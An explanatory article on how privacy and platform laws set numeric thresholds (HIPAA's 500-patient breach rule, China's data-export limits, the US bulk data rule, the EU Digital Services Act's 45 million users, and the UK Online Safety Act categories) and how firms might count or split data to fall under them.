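California's privacy law counts the people whose data a firm trades in over a year, and the GDPR's record-keeping rule counts staff. Other rules count the people in a particular set of data, such as the files a hospital loses to hackers or the customer records a company sends abroad. A dataset is much easier to divide than a company. Anyone with 1,000 records and a limit of 500 can split them into two files in seconds, so the effectiveness of such a limit depends heavily on whether the rule counts the files together.

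### The 500-patient line in US health privacy law

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health-privacy law, applies to hospitals, doctors, pharmacies, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. Under the *Breach Notification Rule* of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), they must give notice after a breach of "unsecured" health information, which in practice mostly means information they had not encrypted.

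Congress chose the number 500 in the HITECH Act of 2009, the part of that year's economic stimulus law that paid doctors to adopt electronic records. The Act includes no reason for the figure. HHS had no power to pick another number and copied 500 into its own rule the same year.

Suppose a clinic discovers on January 2, 2026 that a thief has taken an unencrypted laptop. One more patient's records on the laptop can make a large difference to what happens next.

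| | 499 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to patients | By March 3, 2026 | By March 3, 2026 |
| Report to HHS | By March 1, 2027, with the year's other small breaches | By March 3, 2026 |
| Entry on HHS's public list | No | Yes |
| HHS investigation | Very rare | Routine |

Patients learn of a theft at the same time whether it affects 499 people or 500. The 500-person threshold determines how soon the regulator, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is told and whether the clinic appears on a public list that the industry calls the "wall of shame". In 2021 HHS received 609 reports of breaches affecting 500 or more people and opened an investigation into every one. It received 63,571 reports of smaller breaches and opened 22 investigations. The smaller breaches affected about five people each on average, so most were far below the threshold.

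An organization has a separate duty to tell the news media when a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state. HHS commentary reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* gives the example of a breach that affects 600 people, 300 in one state and 300 in another jurisdiction. The organization must notify HHS promptly but need not tell the media.

The rule counts each breach separately, so a clinic that has ten unrelated breaches in a year, each affecting 300 patients, never reaches the 500-patient threshold, although it has lost 3,000 records. Patients are also counted separately for each healthcare provider. If hackers break into a billing contractor that holds records on 300 patients from each of 20 clinics, no single clinic reaches the threshold, though the contractor may choose to file one report for all 6,000 patients.

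### The cluster at 500 and 501

Outsiders cannot check for bunching just below the line, because the public list begins at 500. HHS holds the smaller reports and could.

The public data show a cluster of reports at the threshold, but on the regulated side. *How does HHS follow up on reports that 500 were affected*, an article by the news site DataBreaches, found 57 reports from 2023 that gave the number of patients as exactly 500 or 501. HHS received a little over 700 large-breach reports that year. Even if all of them had involved between 500 and 1,000 people, spread evenly, only about three would have given either of those numbers.

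Most of the 57 are placeholders. According to HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, organizations sometimes report a breach before they know how many records it exposed, to meet the 60-day deadline. An entry of 500 or 501 therefore usually means at least 500, with the final number to follow. Organizations may use 501 because it meets both thresholds in the law, which requires prompt reports for breaches affecting 500 or more people but public listing only for those affecting more than 500.

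An organization that files a placeholder has accepted the heavier duties, so the cluster is not evidence that anyone avoided them. But placeholders make the list a less reliable record of harm, because a breach of 80,000 patients can appear on it as one of the smallest. Vanwyk, in *A Note About 500 Breach "Markers"*, a post for the compliance company Bluesight, counted 53 placeholders from 2023 that nobody had updated by the end of the year. DataBreaches repeatedly asked HHS how it follows up on these entries and got no reply.

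Some organizations err in the other direction. In a copy of the portal's data on Wolfram Cloud, one entry concerns a breach that investigators found had involved about 260 people, too few for the list. Reporting a low number doesn't protect an organization from a penalty. Alaska's health department reported that the 2009 theft of a portable drive affected 501 people, and in 2012 paid $1.7 million to settle the resulting investigation.

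If organizations avoid the 500-person threshold, they probably do so before any report exists. An organization may decide that a thief never opened some of the files, or that the risk to certain patients was too low to count as a breach. HIPAA allows these judgments, and they leave no public record. Encrypted records are also left out of the count, a rule meant to encourage encryption.

The threshold was still 500 in 2026. Medcurity's *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's analysis, counted 283 reports at or above it between January 1 and June 5, 87 percent of them from hacking and other computer incidents. Medcurity also found that the median breach is getting smaller, but this trend is hard to interpret while an unknown share of the entries are placeholders. A 2020 law extended the breach rules to patient records from federally assisted programmes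 for treating addiction, with compliance due by February 2026. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Breach Portal* now lists those breaches separately, also starting at 500.

### China's 2022 limits on exporting personal data

HIPAA's threshold applies after a breach, while China uses thresholds to decide who needs permission before sending data abroad. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives exporters three routes. The strictest is a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which must approve the transfer. The lighter routes are a standard contract, whose fixed terms bind the foreign recipient, and certification by an approved body.

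The regulator set the first numbers in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), its measures on security assessments. A company needed an assessment in any of these situations:

- It handled the personal data of 1 million or more people and exported any of it.
- It had exported the personal data of 100,000 people since January 1 of the previous year.
- It had exported the sensitive personal data of 10,000 people over the same period. Sensitive data include health, financial and biometric information, people's movements, and anything about children under 14.

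Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecoms networks, needed an assessment to export any personal data. So did anyone exporting "important data", a category tied to national security. The measures list general aims, including protecting individuals and national security, but do not explain the specific figures.

The first test was based on how many people's data a company held in China, regardless of how much it sent abroad. A retailer with 1.2 million Chinese customers needed the regulator's approval to send 50 customer records to its head office in Paris. A company below all the limits still had to sign a standard contract or obtain certification, however few records it sent.

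This gave exporters close to a limit an incentive to split their transfers to qualify for the lighter route. The Cyberspace Administration of China anticipated this. Its *个人信息出境标准合同办法* (2023), which created the standard contract, forbids companies to use methods such as splitting quantities to export data under a contract when it should go through an assessment. The long counting period also made splitting harder, because it began on January 1 of the previous year and so covered between one and two years of exports.

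### The loosening of March 2024

In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China raised the limits. Under its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), small exports of ordinary data need none of the three procedures, and the amount of data a company handles within China no longer matters.

| People whose data a company exports | 2022–23 rules | Since March 2024 |
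|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, under 100,000 | Contract or certification | Exempt |
| Ordinary data, 100,000 to 1 million | Assessment | Contract or certification |
| Ordinary data, 1 million or more | Assessment | Assessment |
| Sensitive data, under 10,000 | Contract or certification | Contract or certification |
| Sensitive data, 10,000 or more | Assessment | Assessment |
| Count begins | January 1 of the previous year | January 1 of the current year |

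The retailer can now send its 50 records without any of the three procedures, provided they aren't sensitive. The provisions also exempt some transfers regardless of volume, including data necessary for a contract with the person concerned, such as a flight or hotel booking, and employee data necessary for managing staff across borders. 段, 胡 and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out in *春和景明，波澜不惊* that exempt transfers do not count toward the limits. A travel site could therefore send 5 million bookings to foreign hotels without any of them counting.

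The reasons were mainly economic. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New Era of Regulation for Cross-Border Transfers in China*, the regulator wanted to improve the business environment, stabilize foreign investment and support data flows within global companies that operate in China. The Han Kun lawyers link the change to other policies of the time for attracting foreign capital, and expect it to greatly reduce the burden on companies that export data only for internal management.

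These reasons support higher limits in general, but they do not explain why the exemption should be set at 100,000 people. 刘 (2024), a researcher at the China Law Society, treats this as a puzzle in *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善*. If the purpose is to protect each person's rights, the risk to each person is the same whether the file contains 90,000 other names or 900,000. A headcount makes more sense as a measure of the danger to the state, since a foreign government can learn more from a large dataset. 刘 argues that the exemptions lift only the controls that protect individuals and should not apply to data that matter to national security.

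The loosening seems to have reduced the regulator's workload. MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* (2025) reports that the regulator had completed 298 assessments by March 2025, 13 more than at the end of 2024. That is about four a month, compared with about ten a month from September 2022, when the system began, to the end of 2024. But one quarter is a short period to judge by, and some of the earlier cases were a backlog from the system's first months.

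### What the shorter count allows

Because the count restarts every January, a company can stay under the threshold by splitting exports between years. Suppose it sends ordinary data on 90,000 people abroad in December and on a different 90,000 in January. Under the 2022 rules, the January batch would have brought the total to 180,000 and required an assessment. Now each batch counts toward a different year, and the company is exempt in both. The 2023 ban on splitting may not prevent this, because it covers only companies that use a standard contract to avoid an assessment. The 2024 provisions have no similar ban for companies that split exports to stay under 100,000 and avoid every procedure.

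The gap is smaller for companies that pass a higher limit within one year. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) summarizes guidance from early 2026 on exporters that begin under a contract or certification and then send data on more than 1 million people, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. These exporters must apply for an assessment that covers everything they have already sent by the lighter route, so starting below the limit only delays the assessment.

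Other changes in 2025 and 2026 kept the main figures. Certification measures from October 2025, in a translation by GMT8 Press, use the same band of 100,000 to 1 million people. Free-trade zones may publish "negative lists", and data not on a zone's list can leave China without any of the three procedures. Shanghai expanded its list regime in May 2026, which China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) describes as easing compliance for foreign-owned firms. The Beijing Municipal Government's *数据出境管理清单* (2025), the list for that city's zone, clarifies that exporters count each person only once, after removing duplicates.

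Since September 1, 2026, companies that process the data of fewer than 100,000 people have also had simpler duties, such as those on audits and consent. Their export exemptions are largely the same as those of 2024, with one added for transfers needed to meet a legal duty, according to China Briefing. The rule does not address corporate groups, according to law firm Reed Smith's *China simplifies compliance for small-scale personal information handlers* (2026). If five subsidiaries each hold data on 60,000 people, it is unclear whether the regulator will treat them as five small companies or as one company with data on 300,000.

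The largest known penalty for breaking the export rules came in July 2026, when Shanghai's regulator fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for exporting personal data without meeting the assessment requirements. The announcement gave no further detail. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) presumes that Ctrip skipped the assessment, filed it incorrectly, or used a lighter procedure meant for smaller exporters. Using the lighter procedure would have avoided the threshold, but this explanation is a guess, and nothing public indicates that Ctrip split its data to stay below the threshold.

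### The US bulk data rule: 100 genomes or 100,000 identifiers

The United States adopted its own limits in 2025, for a narrower purpose. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) applies to deals with six "countries of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) and with companies and people closely tied to them. The department warns in a fact sheet that these countries can buy or gain access to Americans' data through ordinary commercial deals.

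Above the limits, the rule bans selling the data to these buyers. It allows hiring them as suppliers or employees, or taking their investment, only under prescribed security measures. For genomic and related biological data, it bans those arrangements too.

Each kind of data has its own limit. In March 2024 the department published a range for most of these limits and asked for comments. That October it proposed one number for each, and it kept those numbers in the final rule.

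| Kind of data | Range floated in March 2024 | Final rule applies above |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100–1,000 people | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as a person's proteins | None | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 100–10,000 people | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 100–10,000 devices | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 1,000–1 million people | 10,000 people |
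| Financial data | 1,000–1 million people | 10,000 people |
| Ordinary identifiers | 10,000–1 million people | 100,000 people |

According to Biometric Update's *US DOJ issues final rule on foreign access to Americans' PII*, the October proposal explained how the Justice Department set the limits. The department assessed how a hostile government could exploit each kind of data and how serious the consequences would be, then gave the most sensitive kinds the lowest limits. It considered what the data reveal to a human analyst, whether the people they describe can change them, and how easily a computer can process them in large quantities.

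Genomic data rank highest under this approach because people cannot change their genomes, which contain information about their health and their relatives. Fingerprints and faces are also nearly permanent. A phone's location history can show where a soldier sleeps and whom an official visits. Health and financial records can expose a person to blackmail or pressure, but they go out of date. Ordinary identifiers, such as a social security number paired with an advertising ID, reveal little on their own and matter mostly because they link other datasets.

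The department's method justifies its ranking of data types better than the exact limits. Every limit is a power of ten, and arguing that genomes are more sensitive than bank records does not show that the limit for genomes should be 100 people instead of 50 or 300. The department did at least publish a ranking and a range of possible limits and invite objections, which is more than Congress did for HIPAA's threshold of 500.

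The rule sets no minimum for location data from listed sensitive government sites or for data that a seller markets as concerning government personnel, so it covers even one person's data. If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest applicable limit governs, so adding genomes to a large mailing list lowers the limit to 100. The rule also applies to anonymized and encrypted data, so removing names doesn't avoid the limits.

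### Sending several small batches

The rule combines all transactions between the same American party and the same foreign party over the preceding 12 months. Suppose an American genetic-testing company uses a laboratory in Shanghai and sends it data on different patients each time, and none of the rule's exemptions, such as those for certain clinical trials, applies.

| Date | People in the batch | Total over the preceding 12 months |
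|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2026 | 45 | 45 |
| June 15, 2026 | 40 | 85 |
| November 20, 2026 | 30 | 115 |

Each batch is under 100, but the third brings the total to 115, so the company may not send it. It could send data on 15 people instead, since the ban applies only above 100. If it waited until March 2027 to send the whole batch, the February transfer would no longer count and the total would be 70. Waiting only until January would not help, because the count covers a rolling 12 months and does not reset each January as China's does. In effect, the company can send data on at most 100 new people to the laboratory in any 12 months.

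Adding up transfers is less effective when a company splits them among recipients. If the company sent the November batch to a second, unrelated laboratory in Beijing, the count for that sender and recipient would be 30. The same would be true if a separate American subsidiary sent it. The rule covers these cases by banning any transaction whose purpose is to evade its prohibitions, as well as conspiracies to violate them. The government must then establish why the company changed laboratories. An email about staying under 100 would prove that it meant to evade the rule, but a lower price at the second laboratory might be a complete defence. Adding up transfers over time requires no proof of purpose, so it is the stronger protection wherever it applies.

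A 2024 statute also forbids data brokers to transfer Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control, however few people the data covers. A broker that keeps every sale to a Chinese buyer below the Justice Department's limits can still break the law.

The rule took effect on April 8, 2025, but the department delayed full enforcement until July 9, according to Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data"*. Duties to vet business partners, commission audits and file reports followed in October, on the schedule described in National Law Review's *DOJ Finalizes Rule Implementing EO 14117* (2025). A correction from the Department of Justice (2025), effective April 18, fixed a mistaken cross-reference and did not change the limits.

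## The EU Digital Services Act: 45 million monthly users

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) bases its threshold on the number of people who use a website or app, as counted by the company that runs it. Limits on exporting data instead count records, which a company can divide into batches. The act covers services that carry other people's content, including social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines. Most have basic duties, such as handling reports of illegal content. The heaviest duties apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, and only after the European Commission designates them. The Commission made its first 19 designations in April 2023. Its list, updated on November 6, 2026, shows 28 in force, 25 for platforms and three for search engines.

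### A tenth of the population

The EU had about 447 million inhabitants in 2020, and lawmakers set the threshold at roughly 10 percent of that. The General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, explained their reasoning in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). Once a service reaches a significant share of the population, the risks it poses may have a disproportionate effect on the EU as a whole. These risks include illegal content, damage to elections and public debate, and harm to children and to users' mental health.

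Harms of this kind grow with reach, and Rijo (2026) gives this in *Explaining VLOP* as the reason for counting people instead of revenue. A dangerous phone charger sold on a site with 50 million shoppers can injure more people than the same charger on a site with 50,000 visitors. This argument supports counting users, but it would fit a threshold of 5 or 15 percent of the EU population just as well. Lawmakers called 45 million an "operational threshold", a fair name for a round share that is easy to apply.

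In its impact assessment, the Commission also considered "qualitative" criteria, meaning a judgment about each platform's effect on society and the economy. It rejected them because deciding case by case would create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive.

The DSA also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level. The Commission must then adopt a delegated act that resets the threshold to 10 percent of the new population, rounded to the nearest million. This would happen if the population rose above about 470 million or fell below about 425 million. It was about 450 million in 2025, so the threshold has not changed. The 5 percent margin means platforms don't have to adapt to a new figure every year. American state privacy laws have no similar adjustment. Iowa's threshold, for example,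 stays at 100,000 residents regardless of the state's population.

The Commission reviewed the threshold in November 2025 and found it well suited to a fast-changing market, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a summary by UKE, Poland's communications regulator.

### Duties and fees above the line

Once the Commission notifies a service of its designation, the service has four months to comply with the extra duties. It must assess the systemic risks its design creates and take steps to reduce them, which can mean changing its features, terms or advertising. It must pay for an independent audit and set up an internal compliance department. It must also offer a version of its recommendations not based on profiling, publish a searchable archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide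 turnover. The largest so far on the Commission's list are €550 million for the Chinese marketplace AliExpress in July 2026 and €200 million for its rival Temu in May 2026.

Designated services also pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the services in proportion to their user numbers. No provider pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income, so a company with a profit of €1 billion owes at most €500,000, and a company with no profit owes nothing, however many users it has. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to cover the following year (Kroet, 2025), up from a previous total of €45 million (Bertuzzi, 2025).

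Even companies far above 45 million users therefore benefit from a lower count, because it reduces their share of the fee. But the fee is small compared with the cost of the other duties and the possible fines, so services near the threshold have the strongest incentive to report a low number.

### Who counts as an active recipient

Every platform and search engine larger than a small business must publish its number of monthly active recipients in the EU at least once every six months. The first figures were due on February 17, 2023. Each figure is an average over six months, which softens seasonal peaks.

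Suppose a gift marketplace has 62 million monthly users in November and December and 40 million in every other month. Its average from July to December is 47.3 million, so the Commission can designate it. Its average is 40 million from January to June and 43.7 million over the whole year. The marketplace would still stay on the list, because the Commission ends a designation only when a service has been below the threshold for an uninterrupted year.

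A recipient is "active" on a platform if they ask it to host information or are exposed to information that it hosts, even if they don't click, comment or buy. Garot (2026), in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*, explains how the General Court applied this definition in September 2025 in a case brought by the fashion retailer Zalando. When counting active recipients, a platform may not leave out people who have never registered, have bought nothing, refuse cookies or use the app instead of the website. It may leave out accidental visits in which the person saw none of the hosted content.

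The platform still makes several choices about how to count its users. It should count a person with a phone and a laptop once, but it may not track people to identify them. It should exclude bots where possible. The minimum visit that counts can range from three to 45 seconds, depending on the service. A video app with many brief visitors could report quite different totals at the two ends of that range, and both might be defensible.

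The figures on the Commission's list reflect these differences.

| Service | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 45.2 million and 132.5 million | Logged-in users; visits by people who were not logged in |
| Zalando | 74.5 million and 26.8 million | Retail; third-party content |
| WhatsApp | 51.7 million | Users of Channels, its public broadcasting feature |
| ChatGPT | 159.1 million | Users of its web search function |
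| Booking.com | "Above 45" million | No exact figure given |
| Pornhub | "Above 45" million | The Commission's own determination |

LinkedIn's two numbers cannot be added because the larger one counts visits, and one person can make many visits. In a note on Booking.com's entry, the Commission reserves its right to act over the duty to publish a user count.

The definition covers one form of splitting, spreading a service over several web addresses. Amazon has separate national sites for European customers, including those in France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland, and the Commission designated them together as one platform, Amazon Store. Services with different functions count separately, so Google has five designations.

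Under the DSA, the Commission may adopt a delegated act setting a single method for all services to count their users. The Commission's original proposal would have required it to set such a method, but the final text made this optional. The Commission issued guidance in January 2023 but had not adopted the act by July 2026, when Garot wrote.

### Zalando: 83 million or 30 million

Zalando, a Berlin-based retailer, sells its own stock and, through a Partner Programme, other sellers' goods. Under the DSA, an online platform is a service that stores other people's information and shows it to the public. Zalando therefore counts as a platform only for its partners' goods, and the question was how many of its visitors had seen those goods.

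In early 2023, Zalando published a figure of about 83 million monthly users for its whole site, as Courthouse News reported, but it argued that only about 30 million belonged to the Partner Programme. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), Zalando based the lower figure on the gross value of partners' sales. On its website, the company puts the lower figure at 27 million and says that its own retail business makes up more than 60 percent of sales.

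Partners' share of sales is a poor guide to the share of visitors who see their listings. A shopper may look at ten jackets, three of them from partners, and buy one of Zalando's own, which adds nothing to partners' sales. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that partners supply 36 percent of the products people look at (30 million is 36 percent of 83 million) and that visitors choose products at random. If all 83 million looked at two products each, 59 percent of them, or about 49 million, would see at least one from a partner, which is above the threshold. At five products each, about 74 million would. Real shoppers do not choose at random, and some see no product at all, but the sales method gives the right answer only if each person looks at a single product.

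The General Court ruled against Zalando because the company could not tell which of its 83 million visitors had been exposed to partners' information. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, they shared one product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. The Commission was therefore entitled to treat all the visitors as exposed.

The dispute was an honest one, since Zalando published the higher figure, gave the Commission both and defended the lower one in open court. Its complaint about the lack of a counting method also has some force. Zalando's chief executive, Robert Gentz, objected that the Commission had designated Zalando on the basis of visitors and other companies on the basis of users, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The court answered that an overestimate does no harm because designation depends on passing a threshold, not on the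 exact number. That is true for a service with 150 million users, but a service with a real audience of 40 million would come under the heavier duties solely because a generous method counted 50 million.

Zalando also argued that it poses almost no risk. In its first five weeks under the rules, it received 414 notices about partners' products and removed content in two cases. The data cover a short period and come from the company itself, but they support the general objection that counting users does not distinguish a curated shop from a social network. The court accepted that a marketplace can spread dangerous or illegal goods to a large part of the population, and considered that enough.

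Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on November 13, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. The ruling under appeal depended on Zalando's inability to separate its two audiences. While the appeal is pending, the company could label sellers clearly, record who sees which listings and submit a more accurate count. If that count fell below 45 million, it would be hard to call the redesign avoidance, because shoppers would have clearer information about who is selling to them.

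### Amazon's challenge to the number itself

In February 2023, Amazon announced that its store had more than 45 million active recipients in the EU. The current figure is 181.3 million, about four times the threshold. Amazon never disputed its count, but argued that the number of users was the wrong test for marketplaces. The General Court rejected this challenge in November 2025.

Amazon argued that reviews and advertisements on a marketplace mostly concern products, so a marketplace poses little danger to elections or public debate. The court pointed to Amazon's advertising terms, which ban political campaigns, religious advocacy and discriminatory content. Amazon would have little need for these bans if nobody tried to post such material. Amazon also conceded that illegal goods could appear on marketplaces, though it said that small sites and the dark web were worse. The court replied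 that a large marketplace exposes more people to such goods when its checks fail, even if those checks have worked so far.

Amazon had a better argument about geography. A platform that dominates one small country cannot reach 45 million users, so it escapes the heavier duties. A local social network used by 8 million of Hungary's roughly 9.5 million people could distort a Hungarian election more than a marketplace with 50 million customers across the continent. The court answered that such a platform is less likely to create risks for the EU as a whole, and that the EU has its own democratic process. That explains why a European regulator should concentrate on services of European size, but Hungarian voters would still have to rely on national authorities and the DSA's ordinary duties.

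Amazon also suggested a rebuttable presumption, like the one in the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that uses the same 45 million figure. The court observed that Amazon had not denied that a more individual assessment would take longer and cost more. It also applied a lenient standard, under which it would overturn the lawmakers' choice only if that choice were "manifestly inappropriate". The ruling therefore establishes that the 45 million threshold is lawful, but not that it is the best one.

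Amazon is clearly above the threshold, and the legal dispute is about whether size should matter. Tar's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (2026) reported in February that the company had appealed. The Commission also appealed, although it had won. It argues that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge some of the DSA's provisions in a case about a single designation, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

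### The fee rulings

Differences between counting methods that hardly affect designation greatly affect how the Commission divides its fees among companies. To set the fees for 2023, it needed user numbers that were comparable across services, but the companies had used different methods and data, and some claimed confidentiality. The Commission therefore took estimates from two market research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, used a single method for every service and attached that method to each company's fee decision.

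TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (September 2025), the General Court accepted both the common method and the outside data, but it annulled the fee decisions against both companies because the Commission had adopted the method in the wrong legal form. The DSA requires the Commission to set out its detailed method for fees in a delegated act, which means it must consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament and the Council can object. The Commission had instead attached the method to individual decisions, avoiding that scrutiny.

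The companies did not get their money back. The judges kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the rulings become final, because refunds could have left the Commission without funds for supervision. The fees are modest for companies of this size. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

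Fees depend only on a service's size relative to the others. If two services reported 100 million and 50 million users, and a more generous method raised both counts by 30 percent, each would still pay the same share of the bill. The same increase would take a service from 40 million to 52 million users, above the 45 million threshold for designation. The Commission argued that fees and designation were separate procedures, but the court held that the concept of an active recipient must have one meaning throughout the DSA. In Garot's reading, this effectively makes the optional method for designation compulsory.

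The Commission told the court that putting a very detailed method in a delegated act would be "counter-productive", because it might need revising every year as estimating techniques improved. The judges replied that lawmakers had provided for delegated acts so that the method could keep up with such developments. A precise public method would prevent disputes like Zalando's, but even if it were revised often, a platform with 46 million users could use it to work out exactly which visitors it needed to lose to fall below the threshold.

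These cases concerned legal procedure, and neither company was trying to get below 45 million users. The Commission appealed both rulings, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). The 12 months cannot start while the appeals are pending, so the Commission has no immediate deadline to produce a method.

### Telegram and Stripchat

Telegram, a messaging app with public channels that can have millions of subscribers, has always reported fewer than 45 million users. In February 2024 it reported about 41 million. Six months later it published no number and said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The Commission said at the time that it was checking whether Telegram's information was accurate. Telegram was still not on the list in November 2026.

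For a messaging app, only the audience of its public features counts toward the threshold, because private messaging falls outside the definition of an online platform. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based only on its Channels users, although far more Europeans use it to send messages. Telegram could likewise have well over 45 million users in the EU and still be below the threshold.

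Telegram published a count 9 percent under the threshold and then refused to give one. It may have chosen a favourable method, or its channels may really have had 41 million readers and it disliked disclosing business figures. No public document shows which is true, so this is suspected avoidance at most. The Commission can designate a service using any information available to it, and it relied on its own determination for Pornhub. It has not done so for Telegram in more than two years, which weakens the suspicion a little. But outside firms can estimate visits to a website more easily than they can tell who reads a public channel inside an app, so the Commission may lack the evidence.

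The Commission designated Stripchat, a site for live sex shows, in December 2023 and ended the designation on May 27, 2025, after determining that its audience was below 45 million. The extra duties lapsed four months later. The lower count appears to reflect the site's real size, because the Commission made the count itself and nothing public suggests that Stripchat shed users to escape designation. The Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat the day it ended the designation and issued preliminary findings in March 2026. Stripchat's and Pornhub's court challenges to their designations were still pending in July 2026.

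XNXX, another pornographic site, reports exactly 45 million, the lowest number that keeps it on the list. A company trying to get off the list would report slightly less. The figure may be rounded, or it may mean "at least 45 million", like the placeholder figure of 500 patients in American reports of health data breaches.

Platforms larger than a small business must publish their average monthly user numbers in the EU, even when these are far below 45 million. This makes public the data needed to check whether platforms bunch just below the threshold, but too few services have audiences near 45 million for the method to work.

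### ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox

On August 31, 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and the games platform Roblox as very large platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all three had declared that they met the threshold, and they have until January 2027 to comply. Reddit reported 57.2 million users and Roblox 46.6 million. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that only XNXX has a thinner margin over the threshold than Roblox. A count 4 percent lower would have kept Roblox out, and the loose counting rule might have allowed one. Roblox still reported the higher figure, which is some evidence that it is really that large and did not try to avoid designation.

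ChatGPT was far above the threshold when OpenAI first reported a figure in October 2025, but the Commission took another ten months to designate it. The figure was 120.4 million, and Digital Watch's *ChatGPT faces EU's toughest platform rules after 120 million users* specifies that it covered only the search function over the six months to September 30. The figure for the six months to March 31, 2026 was 159.1 million, almost a third higher. The Commission had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but it was unsure how to classify the service.

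The delay arose because the DSA has categories for search engines and for platforms that spread users' content, but none for chatbots. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that may return results in any format. ChatGPT does this when it looks something up on the web, but not when it replies purely from what its model learned in training. OpenAI therefore counted only the people who used the search function. The Commission accepted that number as sufficient and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

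The resulting count of 159.1 million search users leaves out much of what people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that search users are only part of its European audience and that search is not how most people experience it. Someone who discusses their depression with ChatGPT every evening but never prompts a web search is not counted, even though harm to users' mental well-being is one of the risks that the DSA requires large services to assess.

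The duties may still cover those conversations even though they were left out of the count. The Commission has not yet published its decision, but Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They also note that OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", a phrase that could include the chat function. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which could be a precedent for a narrow reading.

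ChatGPT was covered whichever users were counted, but the choice could matter for a smaller rival. Suppose an assistant has 70 million users in the EU and 35 million of them receive an answer drawn from a web search in an average month. It would be below the threshold if only search users counted and well above it if all users did. Zalando had to count everyone because it could not separate its two audiences, but a chatbot company can easily identify its search users because its servers record each web search.

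Such a company also has some control over its user count. In many assistants the software decides whether a question needs a web search, so a developer could lower the count by making the assistant search less often. There is no evidence that any company has done this, and an assistant that searched less would give worse answers about recent events. Counting users works best when using a service means one thing, such as opening a social network. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by using the training compute of the model behind a service, though this doesn't measure how many people use it.

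The Commission's list shows no designations between August 31 and November 6, 2026. OpenAI's first risk assessment under the DSA will be early evidence of whether the company treats ordinary conversations as part of the designated search engine.

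## The UK Online Safety Act: user numbers combined with features

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates many of the same companies as the EU's Digital Services Act, but its heaviest duties depend on both what a service does and how many people use it. Search engines and services that show people each other's content must all deal with illegal material and, where children are likely to use them, protect children from harmful content. The Act adds duties for three categories of service, and a minister sets the conditions for each. Those conditions are in the UK Government's *Threshold Conditions* regulations (2025), in force since February 27, 2025.

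| Category | Monthly UK users | Features required | Services registered, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million | Content recommender system | 11 (both routes together) |
| 1 | More than 7 million | Recommender system, and a way to forward or share other users' content within the service | |
| 2A | More than 7 million | Search engine, with an exception for some that search only selected sites on one topic | 4 |
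| 2B | More than 3 million | Private direct messages | 24 |

Category 1 services must let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users. They must also protect journalism and political content, enforce their own terms consistently, and give adults tools to limit legal but harmful material. Category 1 and 2A services both have duties on fraudulent advertising and risk assessment. Category 2B services mainly have to publish transparency reports and explain how they disclose information about a deceased child's use of the service.

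The user number is the monthly average over the six months before the regulator, Ofcom, begins its assessment. Visitors count whether or not they have an account.

### Where 34 million and 7 million came from

The Act required Ofcom to research how "easily, quickly and widely" users' content spreads and to advise the minister. For Ofcom's *Categorisation* (2024), staff took 101 services that each reached at least 5 percent of British internet users aged 15 or over, and recorded which of 22 features each offered. They replaced the services' names with labels such as "gaming" while working out the thresholds, and compared the results with a named list only afterwards.

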